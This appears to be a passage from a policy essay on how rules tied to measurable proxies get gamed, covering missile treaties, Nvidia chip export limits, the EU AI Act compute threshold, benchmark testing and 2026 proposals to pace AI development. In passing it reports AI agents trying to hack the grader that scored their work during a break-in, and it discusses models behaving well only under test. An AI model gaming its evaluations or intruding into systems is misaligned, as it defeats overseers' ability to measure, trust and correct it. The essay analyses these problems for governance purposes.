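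Later treaties fixed much of this. SALT II, which the United States never ratified, limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and allowed on-site inspections. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors could check how many a particular missile carried. Besides catching cheats, verification allowed the two countries to replace a measure that was easy to count with one closer to what worried them. Even under New START, each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

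### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to slow the development of AI with military uses. A chip needed a licence if its processing score, which combines speed with numerical precision, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China that fell below one of these thresholds.

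| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, the standard model | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, made for the 2022 rule | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, made for the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200, a later standard model | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. It built R1, the reasoning model that brought the company to wide attention, on V3.

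The revised rule of October 2023 dropped link speed as a criterion, so slowing the links no longer helped chips comply. It also restricted chips with a lot of processing power in a small area, so that buyers couldn't get round the limit by combining smaller ones. The lowest threshold for some chips was now 2,400, and Nvidia's H20 scored 2,368. The revision had much more effect than the original rule, because Nvidia had to give up 85% of the H100's processing power to comply. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can produce text with a trained model. That speed became more valuable as developers turned to reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

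In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, because of its memory and link speeds. It reversed course that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it adopted a rule allowing case-by-case approval of chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second, including the H200. The measure is better than in 2022 because it now includes memory, but the limit is far looser. Commercial and political pressure can undo a rule even after regulators have repaired the measure. The policy was still in dispute in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to keep "holding the line on export controls" and also called for cooperation with China on AI safety.

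### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also uses a number as a proxy for danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

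Computing power is easier to estimate than danger, and before a model exists there is little else to measure. But the link between the two weakens as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters active at a time, multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Developers can also get more capability from a given amount of training computation by training a small model on the output of a large one, or by letting a model run more computation when someone uses it.

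The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address part of this by counting the computing power used to generate training data. The Act also treats the threshold as a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A developer therefore gains less by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ than Nvidia did by stopping at 2,368, and it would also have a weaker model. There is no well-documented case of a developer staying below the threshold to avoid the Act, though this would be much harder to prove than with a chip whose specifications are public.

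### Benchmark scores as evidence of safety

Regulators have to test a model to learn what it can do, which gives developers a reason to train for the tests. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), argue that better tests can't permanently solve this. They compare AI evaluation to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, except that a model can learn to behave well under test without anyone designing it to. Developers can also train on test questions by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training set this way.

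One proposal would replace "oversight as control" with "oversight as inquiry". Regulators would treat their own tests as suspect and regularly check whether they still track the danger they were meant to measure. Warning signs would include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, leading models that all score about the same, and scores that improve while results in real use don't. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so a benchmark would lapse unless someone showed it still worked. Regulators would keep several measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and would use evaluators with different incentives. When a test failed, they would study how it failed before writing another.

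Gasser and colleagues point to some partial precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure under which makers of medical devices that use AI describe in advance how the system will change and how they will check each change. In a March 2026 report, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguished six kinds of monitoring for AI systems in use and found that monitoring after release was far less developed than testing before it.

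The sunset clause is the most useful of these ideas for rivals. A developer that ignores a stale benchmark on its own may lose customers, but if the benchmark lapses for every developer on the same day, none of them falls behind for dropping it. The proposal's weakness is that a regulator eventually has to decide whether a company may release a model, and the company needs to know what will count against it. An inquiry with no fixed standard gives both sides more to argue about and well-funded companies more opportunity to influence the result. Gasser and colleagues say that existing institutions can't do this work, but they don't say which ones could. They also overstate their case when they write that "nothing stands between" an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. A model adapts to a test only if its training includes the test or something similar, and keeping the questions private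 can make that less likely.

### Calls to slow AI development

Employees of AI companies describe a situation much like that of the two chatbot sellers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

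In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in, during which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the grader that scored their work. First, each company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", as bank supervisors sometimes have when they work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, they would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also admit evaluators (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

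Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs consider the public exchange an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They say that competitors may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

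The suit raises a real difficulty, whatever its legal merits. An agreement to stop inflating a meaningless score benefits customers and an agreement to stop improving products harms them, but both look the same in the payoff table. The companies aren't neutral judges of which kind they have made. But the plaintiffs' alternative is for each company to slow down by itself, which the model predicts competitors will avoid. That leaves the government as the obvious party to make the restraint mutual and judge whether it serves the public. Amodei had asked it for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety discussions, while Altman said companies could start without one.

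President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but at the end of September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the accord as "police yourselves". A voluntary accord can still help if its audits let rivals discover broken promises sooner, but it does little to increase the penalty for breaking them. By November Amodei was proposing legislation that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

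A company could also pause first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in capability research that ends if competitors don't follow, with staff moved to safety and product work in the meantime. In the chatbot example, holding alone costs a company $2 million a month compared with joining the race. If the rival stops racing too after two months, the company is $2 million a month better off than if both raced, and it recovers the cost in another two months. Pausing first is a good bet if the company can make up a lost month later, but a poor one if a short lead is decisive.

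Slowing down doesn't fix the measure, though. Acemoglu blames the metrics used in training for the recent misbehaviour, and if he is right, a slower race on the same metrics would produce the same faults later. He sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that the industry should judge success as airlines do, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. If customers chose chatbots for reliability and safety, companies would not win business by raising test scores.

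### Whether the United States and China could agree

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees only if each country is confident that the other is also constrained. That confidence is enough if racing alone is dangerous, as in the milder version of the chatbot example. But if each government thinks it could race ahead safely, confidence in the other's restraint makes cheating more attractive, so the agreement also needs penalties. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy.

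A deal must also be worth having for the country that is behind. Amodei says that coordinated pacing could preserve America's lead, which gives Americans a reason to support it and China a reason to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, as Japan eventually rejected its naval quota. He proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, are less worried about America slowing down first. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

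Any agreement would need a measure of its own. Wagman suggests that the two governments agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in the use of computing power. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to check from outside, as launchers were in 1972. But a country could keep to its quota of chips and use better algorithms to get far more out of each one, just as multiple warheads got more out of each launcher. The negotiators would therefore have to plan to revise the measure.

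Supporters of an agreement reply that verification has worked between parties who didn't trust each other. Amodei cites the Cold War limits on missiles. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could check and the limits of those checks. Another example comes from money laundering, where Wagman used to run Israel's enforcement authority. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, organises reviews in which countries assess one another. It publicly lists those that fall short, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them. At first the reviews concentrated on whether countries had passed the right laws, and some countries passed them but did little to enforce them. Since 2013 the reviewers have also assessed whether the laws work.

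Bank supervisors and the task force's reviewers already have the consent of those they inspect, which AI inspectors would lack at first. The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would rely on each government to report its own incidents.
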